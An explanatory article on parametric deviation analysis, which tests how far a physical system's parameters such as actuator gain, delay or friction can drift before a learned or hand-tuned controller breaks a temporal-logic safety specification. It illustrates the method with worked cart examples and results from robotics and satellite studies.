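# Parametric deviation analysis of controllers: testing how far a system can change before safety fails

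## Controllers, changed parameters and safety limits

Parametric deviation analysis finds how far a machine can differ from its design model before its controller, the program that steers it, becomes unsafe. It applies to any machine that a computer steers using measurements, such as a drone, car, aircraft or satellite. Engineers usually develop the controller in a simulator, where masses, motor strengths and delays have fixed, known values. The real machine has somewhat different values, and often nobody has measured them. The analysis varies these values in the simulator and records where the controller violates a written safety requirement. Control engineers have studied versions of this question for decades. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition suited to controllers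 that learn by trial and error, which are hard to analyse with classical tools.

### The feedback loop

The controller is the steering program, which takes in measurements and puts out commands. The plant is the physical system it acts on, or a simulation of that system. Together they form a feedback loop, because each command changes the plant, which changes the next measurement and so the next command. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, divides the loop into sensing, computation and actuation, and gives household thermostats and aircraft flight control as examples. Feedback can correct errors that nobody predicted. If a motor pushes a little less than expected, some error remains, and the controller keeps correcting for it. But a correction that is too strong creates a new error in the opposite direction,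 and a badly designed loop can make a steady system swing out of control.

Engineers traditionally write the controller by hand. The most familiar kind is the PID controller, whose command is the sum of three terms, proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far (the integral) and the error's rate of change (the derivative). The designer tunes a few numbers, usually against a plant model, a set of equations for how the plant responds. InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German research satellite launched in January 2025, carries a controller with only the proportional and derivative terms, which its engineers tuned by hand in simulation.

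Reinforcement learning replaces the hand design with trial and error. The engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A training program then runs a neural network in a simulator many thousands of times and adjusts it towards commands that earn more reward. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network this way to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. The network received the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and both velocities, and returned a motor voltage. It earned one point for every hundredth of a second that the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the middle of its track and the pendulum stayed within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

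Learned controllers have also reached orbit. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained one entirely in simulation and uploaded it to the InnoCube satellite, where it replaced the hand-tuned controller during test manoeuvres. The simulator had left out two problems with the satellite's reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn it. The wheels could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and they sometimes stopped responding near zero speed. The learned controller still brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in all seven trials. The hand-tuned controller did so in three of seven, but *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) rightly treats this result as context rather than a head-to-head comparison, since nobody had tuned that controller for high performance. Stewart, Chapin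 and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, replaced the standard motion control of Astrobee, NASA's free-flying robot on the International Space Station, with a trained network.

These controllers worked despite a reality gap, the difference between the simulated plant and the real one, but Xu and Tran's pendulum shows how the same approach can fail. They trained one network on simplified equations that left out friction and another on fuller equations of their laboratory rig. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation, but on the real cart the network trained on the simplified equations failed in three of five runs and shook constantly in the other two. The network trained on the fuller equations held the pendulum up and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

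### What actuator gain is

Perhaps the simplest way a real plant can differ from its model is by executing commands more weakly or strongly than intended. The actuator gain is the factor that multiplies a command before it becomes a physical action. Its nominal value is 1. At 0.8, the machine delivers 80% of the commanded action, and at 1.2 it delivers 120%.

A weak battery lowers the actuator gain. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured how the rotors of a 38 g drone respond to voltage and fitted a formula in which rotor speed grows as voltage to the power 0.802. By that formula, a drop from 4.2 to 3.7 volts at the same motor setting slows the rotors by about 10 per cent. Thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed, so it falls by about 18 per cent, giving an actuator gain of about 0.82.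 The drone's firmware compensates by driving the motors harder as the voltage falls, but only until they reach full power, which can happen in a sharp turn. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Control under Voltage Drop for Rotor Drones*, show that a larger drone with an ordinary controller gradually sinks over a long flight as the voltage drops. They trace the loss of height to motor electronics that send out a speed command without checking whether the rotor reaches that speed.

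Wear has a similar effect on motors. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) models a weakened joint in a four-legged robot by multiplying the commanded torque by an efficiency between 0 and 1, which is an actuator gain. In one case in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a walking robot with five degraded joints lost its balance under a baseline controller but kept moving forward under a controller that received information about each joint's health.

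A badly calibrated steering servo can make the actuator gain too high or too low. On MuSHR, a small open-source research car, the software computes the servo position as a gain times the steering angle, plus an offset. If the gain is wrong, the car turns too sharply or too little on every bend. Builders of the similar F1TENTH car find the right value with a tape measure. According to F1TENTH's *Calibrating the Odometry*, a half circle at full steering should measure 1.784 m across, and the builder adjusts the gain until it does. A builder who skips this hour of work doesn't know the car's actuator gain.

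### A stable cart that hits the wall

How much gain error a controller can tolerate depends on whether the goal is stability or safety. A loop is stable if disturbances die away and the system settles back towards its target. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe system as one that never leaves a set of acceptable states. The paper traces the idea of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. Safety there means that bad things never happen, whereas liveness means that good things eventually do. The paper classes stability with liveness because a stable system eventually reaches its target.

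A cart on a straight track is enough to show the difference. It starts at position x = 1 and should go to 0. At each step the controller measures x and issues the command u = −0.8x, and the cart moves to

x_next = x + g·u,

where g is the actuator gain. The specification, the precise statement of what the system must do, has two parts. The cart must never pass a wall at −0.5, and from step 5 onwards it must stay within 0.1 of the target.

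Substituting the command into the equation of motion gives x_next = (1 − 0.8g)x. Each step multiplies the position by 1 − 0.8g, so a cart that starts at 1 is at (1 − 0.8g)^k after k steps. With the nominal gain, g = 1, the multiplier is 0.2 and the cart moves from 1 to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008.

*Stability.* The position shrinks towards 0 exactly when the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which holds for every g between 0 and 2.5. At g = 0 the cart never moves, and at g = 2.5 it jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

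While the multiplier is positive, the cart approaches 0 from one side and never comes near the wall. A negative multiplier makes it overshoot 0. In a stable loop the first overshoot is the deepest, so it is enough to check that 1 − 0.8g is at least −0.5 at step 1, which gives g ≤ 1.875.

The deadline requires the position to be within 0.1 of the target after five steps, so the multiplier's absolute value can be at most the fifth root of 0.1, about 0.631. This means the gain g must be at least 0.461. The deadline alone would allow gains up to 2.039, but the cart goes through the wall at a lower gain than that.

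The specification therefore holds only for g from about 0.461 to 1.875, a little more than half of the stable range.

| Gain g | Multiplier | Position at step 1 | Position at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.145 | stable, too slow |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.078 | meets the specification |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | meets the specification |
| 1.8 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.016 | meets the specification |
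| 2.0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.078 | stable, hits the wall |
| 2.6 | −1.08 | −1.08 | −1.469 | unstable |

In the row for g = 2, the cart's calculated motion settles reasonably quickly but passes through the wall. Whether the cart hits the wall also depends on where it starts. From x = 0.8, the same gain would carry it only to −0.48, just short of the wall, although the loop is exactly as stable as before.

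A deadline is a slightly different kind of requirement from a wall, but in parametric deviation analysis a gain counts as safe only if the cart meets the whole specification, including the deadline. An engineer can test a deadline such as "within 0.1 from step 5 on" because the cart can miss it at a definite moment. Without a deadline, no finite test could refute the claim that the cart will eventually arrive, since it might still arrive later.

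Xu and Tran found the same split in simulation when they ran the network from the simplified pendulum model on the fuller equations. The pendulum stayed balanced, but the cart moved past its 0.2 m limit.

### Gain margin

Gain margins are a standard measure of how much gain error a control loop can tolerate. Engineers multiply the plant's response by a factor g and find the interval around g = 1 in which the loop stays stable. The ends of that interval are the gain margins. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines them this way and considers only positive factors, assuming that the model has the sign of the plant's gain right. The cart's margins are 0 and 2.5. Since the lower margin is 0, the loop stays stable for any positive g below 1, so an engineer would probably quote only the upper margin, as 2.5 or about 8 decibels.

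Gain margins are appealing partly because they are easy to compute and compare. The University of Illinois' *Gain Margin* lecture analyzes a loop with quite different dynamics and also finds limits of 0 and 2.5. It gives a rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable for all gains from 0.5 to 2. The cart satisfies this rule because it is stable between 0 and 2.5, yet at a gain of 2 it goes through the wall. This doesn't contradict the rule, which covers only stability and doesn't account for the wall.

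Real plants also differ from their models in several ways at once. Suppose the cart's position sensor reports s times the true position, so the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.8gs. An actuator gain of 1.4 is harmless on its own, and so is a sensor factor of 1.4. Together they act like a gain of 1.96, and the cart reaches −0.57. Finding a safe interval for each parameter separately would not reveal this, even if both intervals were correct.

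Seiler and colleagues warn that classical stability margins can miss the effect of simultaneous changes. Besides the gain margin, engineers use a phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Each margin assumes that the other quantity stays fixed, but measurements from many hard disk drives show both gain and phase drifting from the design model at high frequencies. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that stays stable for gains from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45 degrees. Both figures are respectable by the usual standards, yet a small combined change in gain and phase can destabilise the loop. They write that simple hand-designed controllers rarely had this weakness, but that automated design can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. Testing one command channel at a time can also overstate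 robustness, because a single fault can affect several channels at once, as when a weak battery reduces the power of all four motors on a drone.

The classical definitions assume a linear plant and a linear controller, so they do not fit a learned controller that uses a neural network. The requirements are also often about timing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must stop within three seconds. A reward function cannot directly express this requirement, and no stability margin covers it.

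### The analysis as a sequence

Parametric deviation analysis has four steps and does not rely on a single number. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the steps with a simulated car driving between two boundary lines.

The engineer first chooses the parameters. For the car, these are two actuator gains, one on steering and one on speed. The nominal parameters, written δ0, are the values the controller was designed or trained for. Any changed set of values is a deviation, written δ. In the cart example, δ is just g, and δ0 is 1.

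The specification requires the car's sideways position and speed to stay below fixed limits throughout the run. It is expressed as a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on values that change over time. The formula gives each run a score, which is negative if the run breaks the specification. The worst-case score of a setting, Γ(δ), is the lowest score of any run possible at that setting. Γ(δ) uses the lowest score instead of the average because the average could be positive even if the car broke the specification on one start in a hundred.

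The engineer then repeats the scoring at many settings. Zhang and colleagues' car stayed between the lines at the nominal setting, but with the steering and speed gains changed, the same controller drove erratically and crossed a line.

The settings where Γ(δ) is zero or more form the safe region, and those where it is negative form the unsafe region. The engineer wants to know how close the unsafe region comes to δ0, and whether the real machine could plausibly end up inside it. For the cart, a few lines of algebra show that the safe region runs from 0.461 to 1.875, so the nearest unsafe gains lie about 0.54 below nominal. This algebra isn't available for a neural network and a realistic simulator. Zhang and colleagues call the exact computation intractable, so the engineer has to estimate the boundary from however many simulated runs the budget allows.

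## Turning an unmeasured reality gap into parameters

An engineer can vary the reality gap only after expressing it as a few simulator parameters, and all the results of the analysis depend on which parameters the engineer chooses.

Zhang and colleagues do this for CarRun, their simulated car that drives between two boundary lines. CarRun models a small four-wheeled research car, and the real car could differ from it in tyre contact, friction, mass and motor response. They represent the steering and speed gains with a turn multiplier and a speed multiplier, whose nominal values are δ0 = [20.0, 0.5]. (They once call the second number a "steering multiplier", apparently by mistake, since they define it in terms of speed.) Dividing a multiplier by its nominal value gives the actuator gain, so a turn multiplier of 16 means the car gets 80% of the intended steering.

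A multiplier of 16 could represent a worn servo, a bad calibration or, roughly, slippery tyres, and engineers don't need to know which. They can therefore apply the method to a gap that nobody has measured. The multiplier is an approximation, though, because it weakens the steering equally everywhere, while slippery tyres weaken it more in a fast bend than in a slow one.

### What one setting fixes

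Zhang and colleagues call the adjustable simulator a parametric system. It is a family of plants, one for each deviation δ in a chosen domain. Each δ fixes how a run starts and how the plant moves from one state to the next:

x₀ ~ I^δ and x_{t+1} ~ T^δ(x_t, u_t).

Here ~ means "is drawn at random from". I^δ is the probability distribution of the starting state, and T^δ is the distribution of the next state when the plant is in state x_t and receives command u_t. The controller and the specification stay the same across the family. The cart example is deterministic because I^δ always gives x = 1 and T^δ always gives x + g·u.

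*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, uses a pole balanced on a moving cart, with mass and pushing force as the parameters. The controller keeps the pole upright at the nominal 1 kg and 10 newtons, but at 20 newtons it swings the pole too far and the pole falls.

The definition should include the starting states because a physical change can alter how a run begins. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (*Contact-UAN*, 2026) simulated the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and found that placing it 2 mm higher at the start roughly halved the force between its feet and the ground.

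### What can become a parameter

Zhang and colleagues give wind, changes in a vehicle's mass, sensor errors and steering errors as examples. One number can describe a constant sensor error, and the simulator adds it to every reading. One number can also describe a steady wind, as a constant force. A gusty wind needs at least two, such as its average strength and the typical size of a gust, and T^δ produces individual gusts at random.

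*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of parameters for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The researchers varied these parameters during training, but the same list could be used for testing.

| Difference from the model | What the simulator does | Range |
|---|---|---|
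| Motor strength | multiplies the commanded torque | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Mass of each body part | multiplies the model's mass | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Centre of mass | shifts it | up to 3 cm either way |
| Ground friction | multiplies the default value | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Joint damping | adds resistance that grows with joint speed | 0 to 2.9 N·m·s/rad |
| Delay | holds each command back | 0 to 10 ms |

### Ranges and scaling

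Some ranges come from experiments. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers moved a robot arm through preset motions and adjusted the simulator's actuator parameters until the simulated joints followed the recorded ones. This process, called system identification, yields a good nominal value, and the error left after fitting gives some idea of how wide the range should be.

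Other ranges are guesses, and it helps to mark them as such. Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, label every value in their model as measured, learned from data, assumed or chosen by design. Their machine is a commercial one-wheeled board that speeds up when a motor slides a weight forward. They measured its speed gain, 17.7 mm/s for each unit of weight shift, at a single position. They assumed the 0.8-second lag with which the board approaches its new speed, as well as the ranges of ±20% for the gain and ±30% for the lag.

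The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a narrow training range can miss the conditions a robot will meet, while an overly broad one wastes capacity. Testing over a broad range does not harm the controller, but it finds violations at settings that no real machine would reach. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that very large deviations offer a designer little insight.

To measure a deviation, the engineer also has to put parameters with different units on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues compare two CarRun deviations, [16.566, 0.409] and [15.136, 0.447]. In raw units, the first is closer to δ0, at a distance of 3.43 against 4.86. These distances depend almost entirely on the turn multiplier, whose nominal value is forty times that of the speed parameter. After scaling, the paper gives distances of 0.190 and 0.184, so the second deviation is closer. Dividing changes in turning by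 30 and changes in speed by 0.6 reproduces both scaled distances almost exactly. Dividing by the nominal values instead gives 0.250 and 0.265, which makes the first deviation closer again.

The car behaves the same under all of these scalings, but which deviation counts as smaller depends on the scaling. The most useful scale is probably the engineer's uncertainty about each parameter. If calibration determines the steering to within 2% and the speed to within 20%, a 10% error in steering is much more surprising than a 10% error in speed and should count as the larger deviation.

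### Choosing which parameters to vary

A detailed simulator has dozens of parameters, and each one added to the sweep multiplies the number of combinations. Local sensitivity analysis can shorten the list with little computation. It takes the derivative of the plant's motion with respect to each parameter, at the nominal values, and multiplies it by the parameter's nominal value. The result measures how much a small percentage change in that parameter would alter the motion.

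Xu and Tran used such derivatives to rank the 12 parameters of their pendulum rig. With no controller running, the parameters missing from their simplified equations seemed to matter little, which appeared to justify omitting them. The ranking changed when a controller was running, and it depended on which controller was used. Cart friction, which the simplified equations omit, ranked fifth with the network trained on those equations and ninth with the network trained on the fuller ones. Pendulum length ranked sixth and first, respectively. Xu and Tran suspect that the missing cart friction was a main reason the network trained on the simplified equations failed on the real rig. An engineer should therefore run the analysis with the controller switched on, and repeat it after retraining.

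Even then, a parameter with low sensitivity can cause a failure, because the derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of δ0, and the boundary of the safe region may lie well outside it. For example, the undelayed cart's position at step 5 is (1 − 0.8g)^5, and the cart misses the deadline at a gain of 0.4. But the derivative at the nominal gain is only −0.0064, which implies that a 10% change in gain moves the cart by less than a thousandth of a unit. Neural networks add another difficulty, because many of them have sharp kinks in their output where the derivative is undefined. One of the two numerical methods that Xu and Tran tried gave wrong values for this reason.

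Sensitivity analysis also ranks only the parameters that are already in the model. To find missing ones, an engineer can go through the assumptions behind the design. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify six that control engineers commonly make:

- separate control loops do not disturb each other;
- switching between modes does no harm;
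- the physical model is accurate enough;
- the system stays close to its intended operating point, so that motors do not reach their limits;
- the computer's rounding errors do not matter;
- running the controller in discrete time steps does not matter.

Several of these can be turned directly into parameters, such as a motor's maximum thrust or the length of a delay. Mandrioli and colleagues offer no general method for doing this with the accuracy of the physical model, because a tester has to know which aspects were uncertain when the engineers built the model. They suggest that in a drone, propeller thrust is a more likely source of error than bending of the frame.

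### A delay that a gain sweep misses

The cart example shows what can happen when the list omits a parameter. Suppose the position reading arrives one step late, so the command becomes −0.8 times the previous position. The gain is nominal, and the cart was at position 1 before the run began.

The first command is −0.8, as before, and moves the cart to 0.2. The second command still uses the old reading of 1, so it is −0.8 again and moves the cart to −0.6, past the wall at −0.5. The next step moves the cart even further past the wall.

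| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| One step of delay | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.328 |

The delayed loop is stable, since its swings die away, but the cart breaks both parts of the specification. It goes through the wall and is still 0.328 from the target at step 5.

With no delay in the simulator, a sweep of the gain alone gives a safe region from 0.461 to 1.875, and the nominal gain is well inside it. With one step of delay, the same calculation gives a safe region from about 0.32 to 0.49, so the nominal gain is more than twice the largest safe value. Every run in the original sweep was correct, but more runs without delay would not have revealed the problem.

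Once an engineer thinks of the delay, they can easily include it by making the deviation a pair, gain and delay, with nominal values 1 and 0. A single run at (1, 1) then exposes the danger. Because T^δ may depend only on the current state and command, the engineer adds the previous position to the state. Cha and colleagues do something similar for TOCABI by keeping recent commands in a buffer and retrieving an old one. Local sensitivity analysis would not have helped here, since one cannot differentiate with respect to a delay that comes in whole steps.

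### Parameters that change during a run

Zhang and colleagues' definition keeps δ constant throughout a run. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses one set of parameter values for each training run. Fixed values suit a miscalibrated servo or an unknown mass better than a draining battery or a motor that warms up as it works.

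A sweep of constant gains can pass everywhere and still miss a violation that occurs when the gain changes during a run. The cart without delay stays safe under any sequence of gains between 0.461 and 1.875, because each step reduces its distance from the target to at most 63% of what it was and no step can move it past the wall. The delayed cart, however, can fail when the gain changes. At a constant gain of 0.49, it reaches −0.098 at step 5 and just meets the deadline. At a constant 0.32, it reaches 0.096 and also passes. But if the gain is 0.49 for four steps and 0.32 for the fifth, the cart reaches −0.101 and narrowly fails.

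An engineer can often describe the change itself with constants. For a draining battery, these might be a starting gain and a rate of decline. Harwani and colleagues treat friction similarly. Their board turns when a flywheel delivers a pulse of torque strong enough to overcome the tyre's grip on the floor. They let the torque needed vary from pulse to pulse and use its average and spread as the fixed parameters. A sweep can then vary those two numbers, but this approach assumes that successive pulses are independent.

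### Wrong values and wrong equations

A simulator can differ from the machine because a parameter has the wrong value, or because its equations leave something out or have the wrong form. A parameter sweep can account for a wrong value if its range includes the true one, but it can account for an error in the equations only if some parameter setting happens to produce the same effect.

Fey and colleagues tested the effect of wrong actuator parameters in simulation. They built three altered simulators of the Unitree G1, called easy, medium and hard, by changing five of these parameters together. From easy to hard, the delay grew from one step to three and the error in the joint-angle readings from 0.003 to 0.009 radians. Armature, the motor's resistance to changes in speed, rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times its nominal value, and the offsets in damping and friction tripled. A controller trained in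 the unaltered simulator tracked the commanded speed much worse as the changes grew. In a separate test on the hard version, such a controller lasted on average 32.6% of the 20-second limit, although it completed every run in the simulator it was trained in.

The design makes the trend easy to see, but it covers only three points on one straight line through a five-parameter space. It cannot show whether the delay alone would have made the robot fall, or whether some smaller combination of changes off that line would have been worse. Fey and colleagues also set the easy level to produce a noticeable but recoverable loss of performance, so the levels do not show how far a real G1 departs from its model.

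Cha and colleagues tested both kinds of error on simulated TOCABI robots. They compared three groups of controllers: one trained with randomly varied parameters, one with random forces at the joints, and one with their own method, in which small random neural networks produce torque errors that depend on the robot's posture and motion. When they widened the parameter ranges by 10% beyond the training ranges, the success rate of the controllers trained with varied parameters fell from 94.1% to 89.5% over 2,048 runs.

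Performance dropped far more when Cha and colleagues added an effect that no controller had been trained with. They added a spring of 250 N·m per radian to each joint, pulling it towards its starting position, then commanded a walking speed of 0.8 m/s and recorded the average speed.

| Training method | Nominal simulator | Maximum damping and friction | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied parameters | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
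| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Neural-network torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With the springs, two of the three controllers trained on varied parameters fell and the third made no forward progress. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that method, because its controllers reached only about half the commanded speed even in the nominal simulator. But the other two groups, which had walked well in that simulator, also lost more than half their speed with the springs. On the real robot, with heavier feet and extra batteries, the controllers trained on varied parameters all fell on a soft gym mat, while those trained with neural-network torques crossed it.

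Cha and colleagues explain the limit with a short derivation. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect on the robot as leaving them alone and adding an error torque at each joint. The simulator's equations determine how that torque can depend on the robot's motion, so changing the parameters can produce only certain errors. If the real discrepancy is not one of them, no setting reproduces it, however wide the ranges. Their examples include friction that changes in complicated ways with speed, and motor torque that varies with the angle of the shaft. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) similarly finds that friction and gear play in strongly geared joints do not reduce to a simple change of parameters. Software can also cause a discrepancy. In *Emergent Dexterity*, the simulator computed part of the robot arm's geometry at a different reference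 point from the real controller, and the researchers had to correct this in the code.

The added springs can be either kind of error, depending on which parameters the sweep varies. They are missing physics in a sweep of mass, friction and damping, but a wrong value (250 instead of 0) in a sweep that includes joint stiffness. Many errors in a model's equations can likewise be treated as wrong values once someone identifies the right parameter. Other methods bound the whole difference between a model and a more realistic simulator, so they don't need to identify the cause. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) attempts this.

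Harwani and colleagues simulated a board that had to visit three points in a 5 by 4 metre arena without leaving the arena or coming within 0.6 m of a person. They compared two supervisors, the programs that steer the board. One used average parameter values, while the other, a robust supervisor, allowed for the worst values in its design ranges. On 500 simulated boards with parameters within those ranges, the robust supervisor broke the safety rules in 1.8% of runs and the average-value supervisor in 7.2%.

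They then ran 300 simulations for each of several mismatches. When parameters were outside the design ranges, such as twice the assumed lag or a speed gain 40% too high, the robust supervisor broke the rules in 6.0 to 12.3% of runs and the average-value supervisor in 20.7 to 37.0%. Safety got worse, but the robust supervisor still completed most of its missions.

Changes to the form of the model had uneven effects. When the tyre's grip depended on the direction of the turn, the robust supervisor gave up more often but violated safety in at most 1.3% of runs. Errors in the predicted size of a turn had similarly mild effects, because the braking rule doesn't use that prediction. But the design model also assumes that holding the weight forward brings the board to a steady speed. When holding it forward instead made the board keep accelerating, both supervisors violated safety in at least 99%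 of runs, because they calculated stopping distances from the wrong equation.

The accelerating board is the mathematical limit of the original model as the speed gain and the lag both grow without bound at a fixed ratio. Ranges of ±20% and ±30% are far too narrow to reach it. All these results come from simulation, and the alternative boards are hypotheses, so the 99% is not a forecast for the real machine. Harwani and colleagues conclude that finding out how the real board responds to the weight is the most safety-critical task still open, and they call for recordings of it speeding up and braking.

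## Scoring the controller at one parameter setting

Once the engineer has chosen the parameters, the analysis gives each setting δ a worst-case score Γ(δ), the lowest score of any run at that setting. It scores each run with a simple arithmetic formula and searches for the run with the lowest score. The search is less reliable than the formula because it can miss the worst run and make an unsafe setting look safe.

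### From a requirement to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds a specification out of simple comparisons, such as "the position is at least −0.5". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, while "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment or more. In STL, the cart's specification becomes

always (x ≥ −0.5) and always from step 5 on (|x| ≤ 0.1).

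Engineers can also nest the operators. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give an example from a yearly competition between programs that search for violations. Five simulated cars follow one another. At every moment of the first 65 seconds, there must be a 5-second stretch, starting within the next 30 seconds, during which the gap between the last two cars stays at 8 or more.

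A comparison's score is the margin by which it holds. Zhang and colleagues use the standard rules for combining these margins:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c at one moment | x − c |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A, over an interval | the lowest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the highest score of A in the interval |

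The last two rows follow from the two above them, because "always" is a long chain of "and" and "eventually" is a long chain of "or".

At a gain of 1.8, the cart's positions at steps 0 to 5 are 1, −0.44, 0.194, −0.085, 0.037 and −0.016. The cart comes closest to the wall at step 1, where x + 0.5 gives a wall margin of 0.06. From step 5 on, 0.1 − |x| is lowest at step 5, which gives a settling margin of about 0.0835. Because "and" joins the two conditions, the run's score is the lower margin, 0.06. At a gain of 1.5, the margins are 0.3 and about 0.0997, so the score is 0.0997.

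### Margins on different scales

The gains 1.0 and 1.5 have the same score, although the cart swings much closer to the wall at 1.5. The settling margin can never exceed 0.1, so the wall margin cannot affect the score until it also falls below 0.1. Dividing each margin by its own limit (0.5 for the wall, 0.1 for settling) lets the wall margin affect the score even when it is above 0.1.

| Gain | Wall margin | Settling margin | Score | Score after dividing by the limits |
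|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 | 0.997 (settling) |
| 1.5 | 0.300 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 | 0.600 (wall) |
| 1.8 | 0.060 | 0.0835 | 0.060 | 0.120 (wall) |
| 2.0 | −0.100 | 0.0222 | −0.100 | −0.200 (wall) |

At a gain of 1.5, the settling requirement determines the raw score and the wall requirement determines the rescaled one. Both cart margins are lengths, but in the CarRun specification one margin is a distance from the boundary line and the other is a difference in speed, so the minimum compares metres directly with metres per second.

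Rescaling by positive factors never changes the sign of a score, so the safe region stays the same. But it changes which settings look nearly unsafe, and it can mislead a search. One competition requirement for an automatic gearbox is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. In STL this is an "or": either the engine reaches 3,000 rpm, or the speed stays below 35. A run that peaks at 3,500 rpm and a speed of 30 has margins of 500 and 5, and its score is the larger of the two, 500. Changes in the car's speed don't affect the score until the peak engine speed comes down to within a few rpm of the limit.

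Researchers call this the scale problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) avoid comparing margins directly in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their program works on one part of the specification at a time and spends more time on the parts where it has been making progress. For a simple specification, dividing each margin by a difference that matters in practice is probably enough.

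### Errors in timing

The score measures how far the values in a run could shift before the run fails, not how late the run could be. The cart scores 0.022 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.020 at a gain of 1.85, so the two runs are about equally safe by this measure. However, if everything happened one step later, the cart with a gain of 0.5 would be at 0.130 when the deadline arrives and would fail, while the cart with a gain of 1.85 would be at 0.053 and would pass.

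Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, replace the single number with a curve. For each time shift, the curve gives the largest error in the values that the run can tolerate along with that shift. Separate numbers for values and timing would overstate robustness, because a run may survive either error alone but fail when both occur. Computing the exact curve usually takes too much computation, so they compute a conservative lower bound.

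The main example is a simulated F-16 flight. The jet has to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor by step 581, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 within a 300-step window. The climb limits how much position error the flight can tolerate when the time shift is less than 30 steps, and the corridor deadline limits it for longer shifts. An ordinary score assumes no time shift, so it would reflect only the climb.

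This method shifts a finished recording in time, whereas a delay inside the feedback loop changes the controller's commands. At the nominal gain, the cart's recorded run could be three steps late and still meet the specification, but a single step of delay in the position reading sends the cart through the wall. The curve therefore doesn't replace delay as a parameter in δ. Schön and Lindemann leave the system's dynamics to future work.

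### The worst run and the controller's tolerance

So far the cart has had only one possible run at each gain. Real plants start in different states and meet different disturbances, so one setting allows many runs, and the worst-case score is the lowest among them:

Γ(δ) = min { score of σ : σ is a possible run at δ }.

Suppose the cart can start anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. At a gain of 1.8, a run from 1 still scores 0.06, but a run from 1.2 reaches −0.528 and scores −0.028. No other start gives a lower score, so Γ(1.8) = −0.028.

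The controller tolerates a deviation if the system still meets its specification under that deviation, meaning Γ(δ) is at least 0. The controller's tolerance is the set of all deviations it tolerates. For the cart that always starts at 1, the tolerance runs from about 0.461 to 1.875. With the wider range of starts, it shrinks to about 0.490 to 1.771. With several parameters, the tolerance can have any shape, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it may consist of separate pieces.

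The definition is strict: a single failing run rules out a deviation, however rare that run is. At a gain of 1.775, the cart hits the wall only if it starts beyond about 1.190. If all starts from 0.8 to 1.2 are equally likely, that happens in 2.4% of runs. The strict definition therefore rules out this gain, although a probabilistic definition that allows up to 5% of runs to fail would accept it.

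Under the strict reading, the engineer needs to know only which starts and disturbances are possible, not how likely they are. But if the simulator draws wind gusts from a normal distribution, which has no largest value, some possible gust would overturn almost any vehicle, and no deviation would count as tolerated. The engineer then has to cap the gusts or switch to a probabilistic reading. Zhang and colleagues use the strict reading and leave the probabilistic one as an extension, which would only require replacing Γ with a different function.

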